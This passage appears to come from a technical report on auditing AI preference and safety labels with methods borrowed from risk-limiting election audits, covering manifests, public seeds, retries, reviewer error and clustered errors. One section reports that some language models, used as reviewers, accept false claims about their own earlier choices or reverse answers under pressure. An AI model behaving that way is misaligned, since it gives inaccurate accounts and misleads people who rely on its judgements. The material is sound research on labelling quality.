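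The record for each label must contain the exact prompt and responses, the guideline version that applied, and the label itself. The reviewer must see the same text that the developer will use in training. Appel and Stark reject audits that rely on a voting system's digital images of ballots, because the system being tested produced them. An auditor should be equally wary of a summary or shortened response from the labelling platform. The guideline version matters because a reviewer who applies a newer policy will mark as wrong some labels that were right when the annotator made them, and may pass others that were wrong.

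An election audit can miss a misprinted ballot, which looks like a genuine vote, but a label audit can usually catch a similar mistake. If the platform swaps the two responses after the annotator has chosen, the stored label points to the wrong one. The reviewer judges the stored text afresh and will usually disagree with the label, so the audit counts it as an error.

The auditor also needs a complete list of items, the equivalent of a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each container holds. Hall and colleagues mention a California county whose election software dropped 197 ballots without warning. A sample drawn from that software's records could not have included them. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 labels but the auditor's list omits 300 of them, all wrong. The 9,700 listed labels could contain 484 errors, just under a 5% threshold, while the full set would have 784,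 or 7.8%.

Even perfect agreement in an audit sample cannot reveal that ballots are missing from the count. Georgia's November 2026 audit covered 20 contests and more than a million hand-counted ballots, with a reported match of 99.98% (The Atlanta Focal's *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026)). That figure applies only to the ballots officials counted, so a separate inventory has to show that none were left out.

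In the model of large states in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), making the manifest for paper ballots takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time. The authors warn that manifest errors about as large as the margin can void the audit's guarantee. They propose weighing or measuring stacks of ballots to get a rough count, checking the machine's figures against it, and then counting a random selection of batches exactly.

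Counting the rows in a label file takes seconds, but the auditor also needs to check that it is the right file. They can compare the row count with a count from a separate source, such as payments to annotators or the number of examples the training program loads.

Duplicate identifiers can also prevent an audit from sampling some labels. If two prompts share an identifier, an auditor who draws a prompt and then looks up its label may reach the same row from both, while another row matches no prompt and can never be sampled. Fuller and colleagues analyse this problem for ballots and add a test for repeated identifiers. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing rows from the label file and then fetching their prompts.

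### Fixing the labels before drawing the seed

A supplier who knows which labels the auditor will check can correct only those. With the stake from the earlier worked example, 96 correct labels in a row are enough to certify a set of 10,000 at a 5% threshold, so the supplier could correct the first 96 labels the auditor will check and pass with any number of errors elsewhere.

Election auditors prevent this by having officials publish the results for each group of ballots before anyone can know whether the audit will include that group. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a seed, a starting number for a random number generator. Georgia held its 2026 roll at the State Capitol, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Georgia to Hand-Count Random Ballots in Statewide Audit of Midterm Results* (2026). Because the generator's algorithm is public, anyone with the seed can reproduce the list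 of ballots selected for the audit.

A label audit can follow the same order:

1. The supplier delivers the final label file, and the auditor checks that it is complete.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single label. For a private file, the auditor can lodge the hash with an outside witness.
3. The owner and auditor record the threshold, the risk limit, the rule for setting stakes and the consequences of failing.
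4. They roll dice in front of a witness and feed the digits into a named generator, which puts the items in random order.
5. The reviewer checks items in that order, without skipping any.

The witness matters even when the supplier has no part in the draw, because an owner who already knows where some errors are could privately try seeds until the early draws avoid them. Appel and Stark also want the law to set the risk limit, because an official who chooses it may have a conflict of interest. For label audits, a contract between the owner and supplier could set the limit.

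### Items that the auditor cannot find

Sometimes the auditor draws an item that nobody can review, perhaps because the prompt was deleted or an attached image no longer opens. Replacing it with another item is risky, since the fault that made the original unreviewable may also have corrupted its label.

*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2018) gives a rule for ballots that auditors draw but can't find. Auditors treat each one as whatever would most weaken the case for the reported result. They need an upper bound on the total number of ballots, but they don't have to estimate how many others are missing or make assumptions about ballots they never draw. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and the true total is at most 24,000, they draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a missing ballot.

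In a label audit, a missing item counts as an error, so the score tests the share of items that are either wrong or missing. Because that share can't be lower than the true error rate, the risk limit still holds.

The rule can make an audit much longer. If 2% of the reviewable labels are wrong and 1% of all items are missing, the effect on the score is the same as an error rate of about 3%. At a 5% threshold, this raises the expected number of reviews from 247 to roughly 600. Recovering lost prompts before the audit may be cheaper than paying for the extra reviews.

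### A full count that really happens

The risk limit of an election audit depends on what officials do when the evidence is weak. When Hall and colleagues reviewed American audit laws in 2009, most of the laws did not provide for extending an audit, even after it found large errors. Tennessee officials had to count another 3% of precincts if the first sample showed too much error, but they could choose whether to count any more after that. A 2008 audit in Boulder County, Colorado, found errors in some contests but had no rule for what to do next.

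A label audit can have the same gap. Suppose the score stalls at 6, the budget runs out and the developer trains on the labels anyway. The audit has not certified a bad set, so its guarantee holds, but it has not limited the chance that bad labels reach the model. The owner therefore has to set aside money for full relabelling or commit to discarding the set.

### Repair and retry

A supplier whose set fails will often want to correct some labels and try again. The repaired set is a new label set, so it needs a new hash, a new seed and fresh draws. If 600 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the first audit finds 15 errors in 250 reviews, correcting those 15 lowers the error rate from 6% to only 5.85%. But if the auditor reused the old sample, all 250 labels would now be correct and the set would pass.

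Fresh draws remove that bias but give a bad set another chance to be lucky. If the set is still bad after each repair, its chance of passing at least one of three independent audits at a 5% risk limit can be as high as

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

With ten attempts, the figure is 40%. In his interview about Georgia, Stark similarly called it a biased procedure to keep counting until the count matches the machine's.

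The remedy is to divide the overall risk limit among the attempts before the first one begins. If attempt k has a limit of α_k, it certifies only when its score reaches 1/α_k, and the limits must satisfy

α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ α

The chance that any attempt certifies a bad set is then at most α. This holds even if the supplier uses the results of one audit to decide what to repair before the next, because each audit's guarantee applies to whatever set it starts with.

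The table shows two ways to divide a limit of 5%. The expected numbers of reviews are for a set with a 2% error rate when the attempt begins, audited against a 5% threshold with the best stake. A single audit that used the whole 5% limit would take an expected 247 reviews.

| Attempt | Equal split: limit | Score needed | Expected reviews | Halving: limit | Score needed | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
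| 1 | 1.67% | 60 | 337 | 2.5% | 40 | 304 |
| 2 | 1.67% | 60 | 337 | 1.25% | 80 | 361 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 60 | 337 | 0.625% | 160 | 418 |

The equal split suits an owner who will allow exactly three attempts. Halving the limit each time works for any number of attempts, because the limits never add up to the full 5%, and it favours a supplier who passes early. Either way, the auditor has to record failed attempts, including those by a supplier who withdraws a set and resubmits it under another name.

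Lindeman and colleagues faced a similar calculation when they planned separate audits for two groups of Colorado counties. If both groups' counts are badly wrong and each audit has a 5% limit, the chance that both audits lead to a full count may be only 0.95², or about 90%. One solution is to use smaller limits. The other is to keep both limits at 5% but require a full count everywhere as soon as one group's full count shows too much error. Similarly, a label owner can keep the full 5% for a single audit by ruling out retries and relabelling everything if the audit fails.

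### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Georgia counted every presidential ballot by hand in under three weeks. Reading a vote is quick, and the state had to name a winner regardless of cost. Comparing two long model responses takes far more effort, and relabelling HH-RLHF would take thousands of hours by the earlier estimate. Many owners will not be able to afford full relabelling. Unlike election officials, they can discard a set that fails its audit. They can also relabel the worst stratum and audit the set again if they planned for a second attempt.

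More fundamentally, a label set has no equivalent of a paper ballot. A voter's mark is a physical record of a choice that only the voter was entitled to make, and people counting by hand try to read it correctly. They usually succeed. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, officials could interpret all but about 1 in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes. A reviewer checking a preference label has no such record to read and must make the judgement again, so full relabelling replaces the annotator's opinions with the reviewer's.

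## How often preference and safety labels are wrong, and who decides

A label set's error rate depends on which reviewer the owner appoints, because even full relabelling replaces one person's opinion with another's. For HH-RLHF, comparisons between the recorded choices and fresh judgements have found rates of disagreement from about 15% to 44%.

### One preference set, several reviewers

The lowest figures come from Song and colleagues. They used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged 18.4% of randomly drawn test records to be mislabeled. The model compared each record with the similar record that conflicted with it most, and could see which response the annotator had chosen. Its instructions were to report a label only if it was objectively wrong and to accept the label if the choice was a toss-up. In two random samples of the training data, the same model judged 14.9% and 19.7% of records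 to be mislabeled.

Other models often disagreed with Gemini. Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 review 448 suspicious records, each alongside a conflicting one. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of these cases, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two models agreed on 60% to 68% of cases, and all three agreed on 48%. If each model had flagged cases at random at its own rate, any two would still have agreed 53% to 57% of the time. Suspicious records are probably harder to judge than random ones, so agreement on the random sample may be higher. When Gemini judged 99 training cases twice, it repeated its verdict on 90 of them, so random variation in its answers can't explain most of the disagreement.

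People often disagree with the recorded choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to compare responses from the test data, and they agreed with the recorded choice 56.1% of the time. Wu also cites the dataset's own figure of 63% agreement between its crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

| Reviewer | Items | Share that differs from the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
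| Gemini, ignoring toss-ups | Random test records | 18.4% |
| Three smaller models, asked which response is better | Nearly all 8,552 test pairs | 35–39% |
| Anthropic's researchers | Crowdworkers' comparisons | 37% |
| Wu's participants | 1,000 judgements on 300 selected pairs | 43.9% |

The samples and instructions differ, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers. But the choice of reviewer could decide whether a dataset passes an audit. With a 25% threshold, HH-RLHF would probably pass with Gemini as the reviewer and fail with any of the others.

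### Judging the same thing twice

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone swaps their stated preference. Each participant compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of the choices, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant praised the accuracy of a rejected response that contained factual errors.

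This suggests that asking annotators to confirm a recorded choice is a poor way to check it. It doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because the page showed only one response, and many participants might have made their original choice again if they had seen both.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated similar items differently. They used PRISM, in which people score model responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a person's ratings of two similar items as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

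The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because in four of its seven prompt pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent prompts, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. One annotator rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. More than half of the 44 cases concerned content like this, which gives people little to have a preference about. But inconsistent scores don't always mean inconsistent preferences. Someone who scores everything 20 points higher on one day than another may still rank any two responses the same way.

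### Agreement on safety labels

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce.

People who apply detailed rules to fairly clear cases usually agree. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts judged responses against written specifications and were unanimous on 97.88% of them. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. They were unanimous on 87.7% of responses on average, with a kappa of 0.79, but on only 64% of the responses to one set of attack prompts, Puzzler.

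Difficult prompts produce far more disagreement. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected 1,275 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that were hard for a group of classifiers to label. New human labels matched the original ones for 72% of the prompts, and kappa between the annotators was 0.55. Because these are among the hardest prompts, the 28% mismatch rate isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

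Model reviewers disagree as well. Three automated safety judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. A jury of models in *CHILLGuard* (2026) matched the human consensus on 86.4% of 1,000 Chinese prompts, and most of its misses were obscure borderline cases. Some reviewers disagree because they are stricter than others. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 103 exchanges as harmful, another marked 161 and a model judge marked 163.

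None of these figures is an error rate. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both can make the same mistake. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman explored this with a model in which annotators always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 labels and use both categories equally often, kappa is 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. Yet at 95% confidence, up to 13.8% of the agreed labels could be coin flips that happened to match.

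Kappa can also be low even when annotators usually agree, if one label is much more common than the other. CourtGuard's annotators were unanimous on 92% of responses to one set of attacks and 93% of responses to another, but kappa was 0.53 for the first set and 0.89 for the second.

### Three definitions of a wrong label

A dataset owner has to define an error before choosing a reviewer. A label could count as wrong if it departs from a written guideline, if most of a panel disagrees with it, or if the annotator would later choose differently.

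A label can be counted as wrong when it breaks the written guideline. This definition suits safety labels because the policy exists independently of the people applying it. A certificate could state that fewer than 5% of the labels break a named version of the policy. Agreement figures suggest when this is realistic. When three people each give a yes-or-no verdict, every split leaves one of them in the minority, so each person departs from the majority on an average of a third of the split items. For the experts in *Beyond Binary Labels*, that average is 0.7% of labels. For CourtGuard it is 4.1% overall and 12% on Puzzler, assuming that all three annotators judged every response. These figures make the annotators look more accurate than they are, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

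The definition works less well for preferences. A guideline may require annotators to choose the more helpful response, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. An audit against such a guideline mostly tests whether the annotator and the reviewer interpret "helpful" the same way.

**The panel's majority.** Suppose a panel splits 60 to 40 on a pair of responses. A single annotator drawn at random from the panel, who faithfully reports their own preference, differs from the majority 40% of the time. If s_i is the share of people who favour the majority's choice on item i, the expected error rate of a set labelled by single annotators is

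expected error rate = average of (1 − s_i)

If everyone agrees on 80% of the pairs and people split 60 to 40 on the rest, the expected error rate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The set would fail a 5% audit even if every annotator was honest and careful, and having other people relabel it individually wouldn't lower the expected rate.

The majority vote of a small panel also depends on who is on it. If the population splits 60 to 40, a majority of three randomly chosen people will vote for the minority view 35% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 32% of the time. With five-person panels, the example set would have an error rate of about 9.3%. If a label counted as wrong only when at least four of the five panelists voted against it, the rate would fall to 3.7%. The auditor can give each item a fixed reference label by assigning its panel before drawing the random seed.

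A panel's verdict also depends on who is on it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. A certificate based on a panel should therefore describe who was on it and how the auditor chose them.

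One definition counts a label as wrong if the annotator who gave it later disagrees with it. This is consistent with the idea that a preference belongs to the person who holds it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report that annotators who had marked metaphors in texts withdrew some of the marks when they looked again four to eight weeks later.

But this definition measures only consistency, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would have an error rate of zero. It can also overstate a careful annotator's error rate, because the second judgement is no more reliable than the first. If an annotator independently gets 5% of judgements wrong in each round, the two rounds will differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the items. Repeated judgements are therefore better for checking annotators than for certifying their labels.

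For preference labels, that leaves the panel as the most defensible basis, with a rule that only a clear majority can overturn a label.

### Graded errors and ties

The betting test also works when some errors matter more than others. Lin and colleagues assign a penalty between 0 and 1 to every combination of original and corrected label. The auditor can replace X in the earlier formula with 1 minus the penalty, because the method only needs values between 0 and 1. The audit then certifies that the average penalty is below the threshold.

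Suppose a safety audit gives a weight of 1 to marking a harmful response as allowed, and 0.2 to marking a harmless one as harmful. If 1% of the labels contain the first mistake and 4% the second, the ordinary error rate is 5% but the weighted error rate is 1.8%. The owner must set the weights before the audit begins, or the supplier could argue for lower ones once the errors are known.

When harmful responses are rare, a set of labels can have a low average error rate and still be useless. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, only 1,535 of 41,944 exchanges (3.7%) were harmful, so an annotator who marked every exchange as safe would have an error rate below 5%. The owner can instead set a limit on the share of harmful responses that the labels miss. To test whether they miss less than 20%, the auditor assigns 0.8 to each missed harmful response,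 −0.2 to each correctly labelled harmful response and 0 to everything else, then tests whether the average is below zero. Lin and colleagues extend their method to ratios of this kind.

Asking reviewers to score the severity of each error is less reliable than applying fixed penalties to simple verdicts. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement between pairs of annotators (kappa) was 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a model had explicitly refused, but 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale.

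The owner also has to decide which parts of a label count. *ATBench* (2026) describes a full human audit of safety labels for AI agents' actions. The reviewers changed only a few of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 details, such as the type of failure, across 129 unsafe cases.

Ties raise a similar question when annotators had to choose one response but the reviewer can call the two equal. Suppose the reviewer reverses 3% of the labels and declares ties on another 20%. The error rate is 23% if ties count as errors, 3% if they don't, and 13% if each tie counts as half an error. Not counting ties as errors is fair to annotators who had to choose, but a reviewer who calls every difficult pair a tie will then find hardly any errors. An auditor who uses this rule should report the share of ties alongside the certificate.

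### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far, the reviewer's verdict has been correct by definition. If the owner cares about a standard beyond that verdict, such as the correct reading of a policy, the reviewer can also be wrong. Let p be the true error rate, m the share of wrong labels that the reviewer misses, and f the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer rejects a share 1 − m of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, so the observed error rate is

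q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the wrong labels (m) and flag 4% of the correct ones as wrong (f). The observed error rate (q) is then 1.6% + 3.9%, or 5.5%, so a good set looks too bad to pass an audit with a 5% error threshold. If 8% of the labels are wrong, and reviewers miss half of them and flag no correct ones, the observed rate is 4%, and a bad set looks good enough to pass. The risk limit still holds for the observed rate, but it doesn't protect against errors by the reviewers.

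*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two models to check ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. In a random sample of 292 images, human relabelling found that 11.0% of the labels were wrong. The models caught just under half of those errors and also rejected some correct labels, which gave an error rate of 7.5%. An audit with a 10% threshold should fail a dataset with an 11.0% error rate, but could pass it if these models were the reviewers.

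An auditor who knows m and f can adjust the threshold. Putting ε in place of p gives

ε′ = ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)f

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit when another model judges its answers. The conversion works as long as the reviewer rejects wrong labels more often than correct ones. The table applies the formula to a set with 2% errors and a true threshold of 5%. The expected number of reviews is calculated for a 5% risk limit and the best stake, as if the list were infinite.

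| Missed errors (m) | False alarms (f) | Observed rate | Adjusted threshold | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 247 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 311 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 503 |
| 0% | 4% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 518 |
| 20% | 4% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 750 |

Because most labels are correct, even a low false-alarm rate adds many reviews to an audit. A 4% rate roughly doubles the number needed, about the same effect as missing half of all the errors. Checking every rejected label a second time can therefore save many reviews, provided the auditor measures the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f for the two checks together.

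### What it costs to measure the reviewer

In practice, the auditor has only estimates of m and f. To be safe, the adjusted threshold must use an upper bound on m and a lower bound on f, because a bad set looks best when the reviewer misses many errors and raises few false alarms. Each bound can be wrong, and that possibility uses up part of the risk limit. If the bounds fail with probabilities δ_m and δ_f, and the audit itself runs at a risk limit of α_audit, then

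chance of certifying a bad set ≤ α_audit + δ_m + δ_f

An auditor can avoid the last term by assuming f is zero, which makes the adjusted threshold ε(1 − m), with m set to its upper bound. This is always safe, but with 4% false alarms, the good set in the table would appear 5.5% wrong and fail the 4% threshold.

Measuring the miss rate m requires a collection of known errors. Guo tested a human reviewer, who couldn't see any model's output, on 14 known errors, and the reviewer missed four. That suggests a miss rate of 29%, but with so few examples, a bound that fails at most 2.5% of the time allows a true rate as high as 58%. At that rate, a 5% threshold would fall to 2.1%. An audit using the other 2.5% of risk would take about 3,000 reviews for a set with 2% errors, even if the reviewer never raised a false alarm.

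If the reviewer had instead missed 40 of 200 known errors, the bound would be about 26% and the audit would take about 480 reviews. But finding 200 natural errors would require carefully checking about 10,000 labels if 2% of the labels are wrong. The auditor could create errors by reversing clear-cut choices, but these would be easier to spot than natural ones, so the reviewer would seem better at catching errors than they are.

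Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from a small sample with human labels and lower the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose the sample has 100 labels, five of them wrong, and gives estimates of 20% for m and 4% for f. Their formula would lower the adjusted threshold from 7.8% to 4.3% or less. A set with a true error rate of 2% could not pass, because the cheaper reviewer would flag about 5.5% of its labels. The set could not pass until people had checked about 230 labels, however many the cheaper reviewer checked. A betting audit that relied on the same trusted people would need only about 247 reviews in total. Their formula also relies on a normal approximation at one fixed sample size, so it can't simply replace the threshold in an audit that can stop at any time.

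Using a cheap reviewer and correcting for its mistakes therefore makes sense mainly if one set of measurements can serve many audits. Reusing them is risky because the miss rate depends on the material. The joint verdict of Guo's two models found 68% of the errors on images that classifiers had struggled with, 47% on random images, and only one of the 14 errors that a human reviewer found in a sample from another collection, ImageNet-A. Corrections based on the other images gave estimates between 0% and 3% for ImageNet-A's error rate, while the human reviewer's labels gave 10%.

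### Reviewers who see the original label

A reviewer who sees the annotator's choice may approve it without checking. If the reviewer judges half the items properly and approves the rest unread, the observed error rate halves. An otherwise perfect reviewer would then have a miss rate of 50% and no false alarms, as in the example where an 8% error rate looked like 4%.

Wu's findings suggest that model reviewers are at risk too. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the models had given no reasons for their first choice. Telling a model that the other response was much better and asking it to reconsider had a far stronger effect. Half of the 13 models with valid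 results changed their answer at least 91% of the time. Newer models may resist better, and none of these tests showed a reviewer another annotator's label, but the results are a good reason for an auditor to hide such labels from model reviewers.

For preferences, an auditor can easily hide the recorded label from the reviewer. The reviewer sees the prompt and the two responses in random order and picks one, and the auditor's software compares that choice with the record. Disputes can also be settled without revealing who proposed which label. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators label each safety example independently. If they disagree, or a model objects, three people who weren't involved vote on anonymized proposals.

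### Model reviewers that share the annotator's errors

Blind review doesn't help if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the annotator. Suppose a model labelled the set and got 8% of the items wrong. A similar model reviews the labels, repeats three quarters of those mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct labels. The observed error rate is 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.92 × 0.01, or 2.9%, so the set would probably pass an audit that allows 5% errors.

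Adding models helps only if their errors differ. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a relabelling process that accepted a safety label whenever three models agreed, which settled 20,133 examples. Three models that are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no labels would all be wrong together 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they shared every error. In the second case, requiring agreement would catch no errors. Gao and colleagues note that errors by different language models are often highly correlated. Song and colleagues acknowledge that shared assumptions may explain part of the agreement between their model reviewers and the models they tested.

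A model reviewer may catch nearly every label that the auditor reversed on purpose and still miss most of the annotating model's real mistakes. To measure what share of these real mistakes the reviewer misses, the auditor therefore needs people to find some of them first.

Models are safer to use as the control variate described earlier, with people supplying the reference labels. Gao and colleagues' method uses model judgements in a similar way, without assuming that they are unbiased or independent. If the models share the annotator's errors, the audit will take longer, but the risk limit will still hold.

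## Where independent sampling fails in labelling pipelines

Wrong labels tend to come in groups. An annotator misreads the guideline and gets a whole category wrong, or a team grows careless in the last week of a project. Many statistical methods assume that errors occur independently, but a betting audit remains valid with grouped errors if the auditor draws labels at random from a fixed list. The guarantee fails if someone chooses the labels in another way or applies the result to labels outside the list.

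### Independent draws, not independent errors

Suppose two sets of 10,000 labels each contain 500 errors. A single team made all the errors in one set, while hundreds of annotators made a few each in the other. If the auditor shuffles each set and checks labels in the shuffled order, every arrangement of the 500 wrong and 9,500 correct labels is equally likely in both. The two audits therefore have the same chance of passing and need the same number of reviews on average, provided the stakes depend only on earlier verdicts. An auditor who also uses who made each label to set the stakes may get a different chance of passing, but never one above the risk limit.

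The shuffle supplies all the randomness the test needs. Candès and colleagues use the same idea in PAC labelling, where the probabilities come only from the method's own random choices.

Klie and colleagues state that their model assumes independent and identically distributed errors, but their exact plans don't need this assumption. They note themselves that their inspection sample doesn't depend on how the annotators made their errors. The plans use the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of finding a certain number of errors in a random sample from a finite list, wherever the errors are. They still give sound practical advice, which is to sample whole sentences instead of single marked names, and whole images instead of single outlined objects, because neighbouring labels often depend on each other. This dependence matters if the reviewer checks everything in a sentence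 and the auditor then counts each name as a separate draw.

AAELI, the method that Gao and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, assumes that comparisons arrive independently from a distribution that never changes. It needs some assumption about the data because it estimates an average over an endless supply of comparisons, which cannot be shuffled like a finite list. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version of the betting method for streams assumes somewhat less. Each new observation must have the same expected value given all earlier ones, but its distribution can otherwise change.

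### Checking one annotator's work

Suppose 100 annotators each made 100 labels. Six misunderstood the task and got every label wrong, while the other 94 made no mistakes. The error rate is 6%, so an audit with a 5% threshold should rarely pass the set. The table shows how often the set passes if the auditor certifies it whenever the sample contains no errors.

| Sample | Labels reviewed | Chance that the bad set passes |
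|---|---|---|
| 59 labels from one randomly chosen annotator | 59 | 94% |
| 6 labels from each of 10 randomly chosen annotators | 60 | 52% |
| 59 labels from the whole list | 59 | 2.6% |
| Every label from 45 randomly chosen annotators | 4,500 | 2.4% |

In the first row, the sample is clean unless the auditor chooses one of the six bad annotators. Reviewing more of the same annotator's labels wouldn't help. An auditor can easily make this mistake if the labelling platform stores a separate file for each annotator or each day, since opening one file and checking the first 59 labels is less work than combining all the files.

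The simplest fix is to combine the files and shuffle the labels. If that isn't possible, the auditor can choose a file with probability proportional to the number of labels in it, draw one label from it at random, and repeat both steps for every review. Each label then has the same chance of selection.

Sometimes the auditor has to review whole files, for example when a reviewer must read an annotator's notes before judging any of the labels. This is cluster sampling. The betting test still works if each annotator counts as one draw. The auditor picks an annotator at random, the reviewer checks all 100 of that annotator's labels, and X is the share that are correct. If all files are the same size, the average of X over all annotators equals the share of correct labels in the set, so the earlier formula applies with N = 100 annotators.

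Sampling whole annotators takes far more work than sampling individual labels. The hardest bad set to catch has five annotators who are always wrong. A random sample of 44 annotators misses all five 5.1% of the time, and a sample of 45 does so 4.6% of the time. Certifying at a 5% risk limit therefore takes at least 45 annotators, or 4,500 reviews at 100 labels each. The betting score gives the same minimum, since it must reach 20 and, with the largest stake, is 19.7 after 44 perfect annotators and 21.6 after 45. If every annotator got 2% of labels wrong, certification would take 62 annotators, or 6,200 reviews, compared with about 247 for labels drawn individually.

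Files of different sizes need a further adjustment. Stark gives two valid methods for batches of ballots, and both apply here directly. The auditor can choose every annotator with equal probability and multiply each one's error count by the number of annotators divided by the total number of labels. But if one annotator made ten times the average number of labels, the result could be as high as 10, which limits the stake just as a large sampling weight does. The auditor can instead choose annotators with probability proportional to the number of labels they made and use each one's error rate, which can't exceed 1.

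Errors can also cluster by prompt. When an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking produces six preference pairs. If the annotator mistakenly puts the best response last, three of the six are wrong. Suppose this happens for 10% of prompts and all other rankings are correct, so that 5% of the pairs are wrong. An auditor who draws ten prompts and checks all their pairs has a 35% chance of finding no errors, even though 60 clean reviews would seem to be enough to certify the labels. The auditor should draw pairs individually or count each prompt as one draw.

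### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure how much precision cluster sampling costs with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels checked per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same annotator. ρ is 0 if finding one error doesn't change the odds of finding another in the same annotator's work, and 1 if each annotator is either always right or always wrong. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independently drawn labels that would estimate the error rate equally precisely. In the first row of the table, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 59, so the 59 labels have an effective sample size of 1.

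Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified if it must answer 299 test prompts without a harmful response. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this test if its prompts are roughly independent. If they came in groups of 25 similar prompts with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only about 153 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed.

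An auditor who checks labels in groups, divides the sample size by the design effect and applies the ordinary test can exceed the risk limit, even if they know ρ exactly. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic. Suppose half of a large pool of annotators make no errors and the other half get 10% of labels wrong, so the error rate is exactly 5% and ρ is 0.053. If the auditor checks 100 labels from each of four annotators, the design effect is 6.2 and the 400 labels count as about 64 independent ones. At that error rate, 64 independent labels would have a 3.8% chance of containing no errors. This is below a 5% risk limit, so the auditor certifies if the sample is clean. But there is a 6.25% chance that all four annotators come from the error-free half, so the auditor wrongly certifies at least that often.

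The substitution fails because the design effect matches only the variance of the two samples, while a risk limit depends on the chance of drawing a sample with unusually few errors. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, makes the same point about a related problem, choosing a cut-off that a given share of a population falls below. There, the effective sample size also depends on which percentile is being estimated. In an experiment on text grouped by document, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

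Uneven workloads make the design effect larger than it would be if every group were the average size. Noonan's formula replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of labels. Suppose the auditor checks 50 labels from each of nine annotators and 550 from a tenth. The average is 100 labels per annotator, but the formula gives 325. With a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as 58 independent ones, compared with 168 if the workloads were equal.

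Having few annotators causes another problem. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts written by the same individuals and found that standard confidence interval formulas were accurate only when they used the effective sample size and adjusted degrees of freedom, which allow for the uncertainty in estimating the variance. An auditor would also have to estimate ρ, which can't be done from a sample without any errors.

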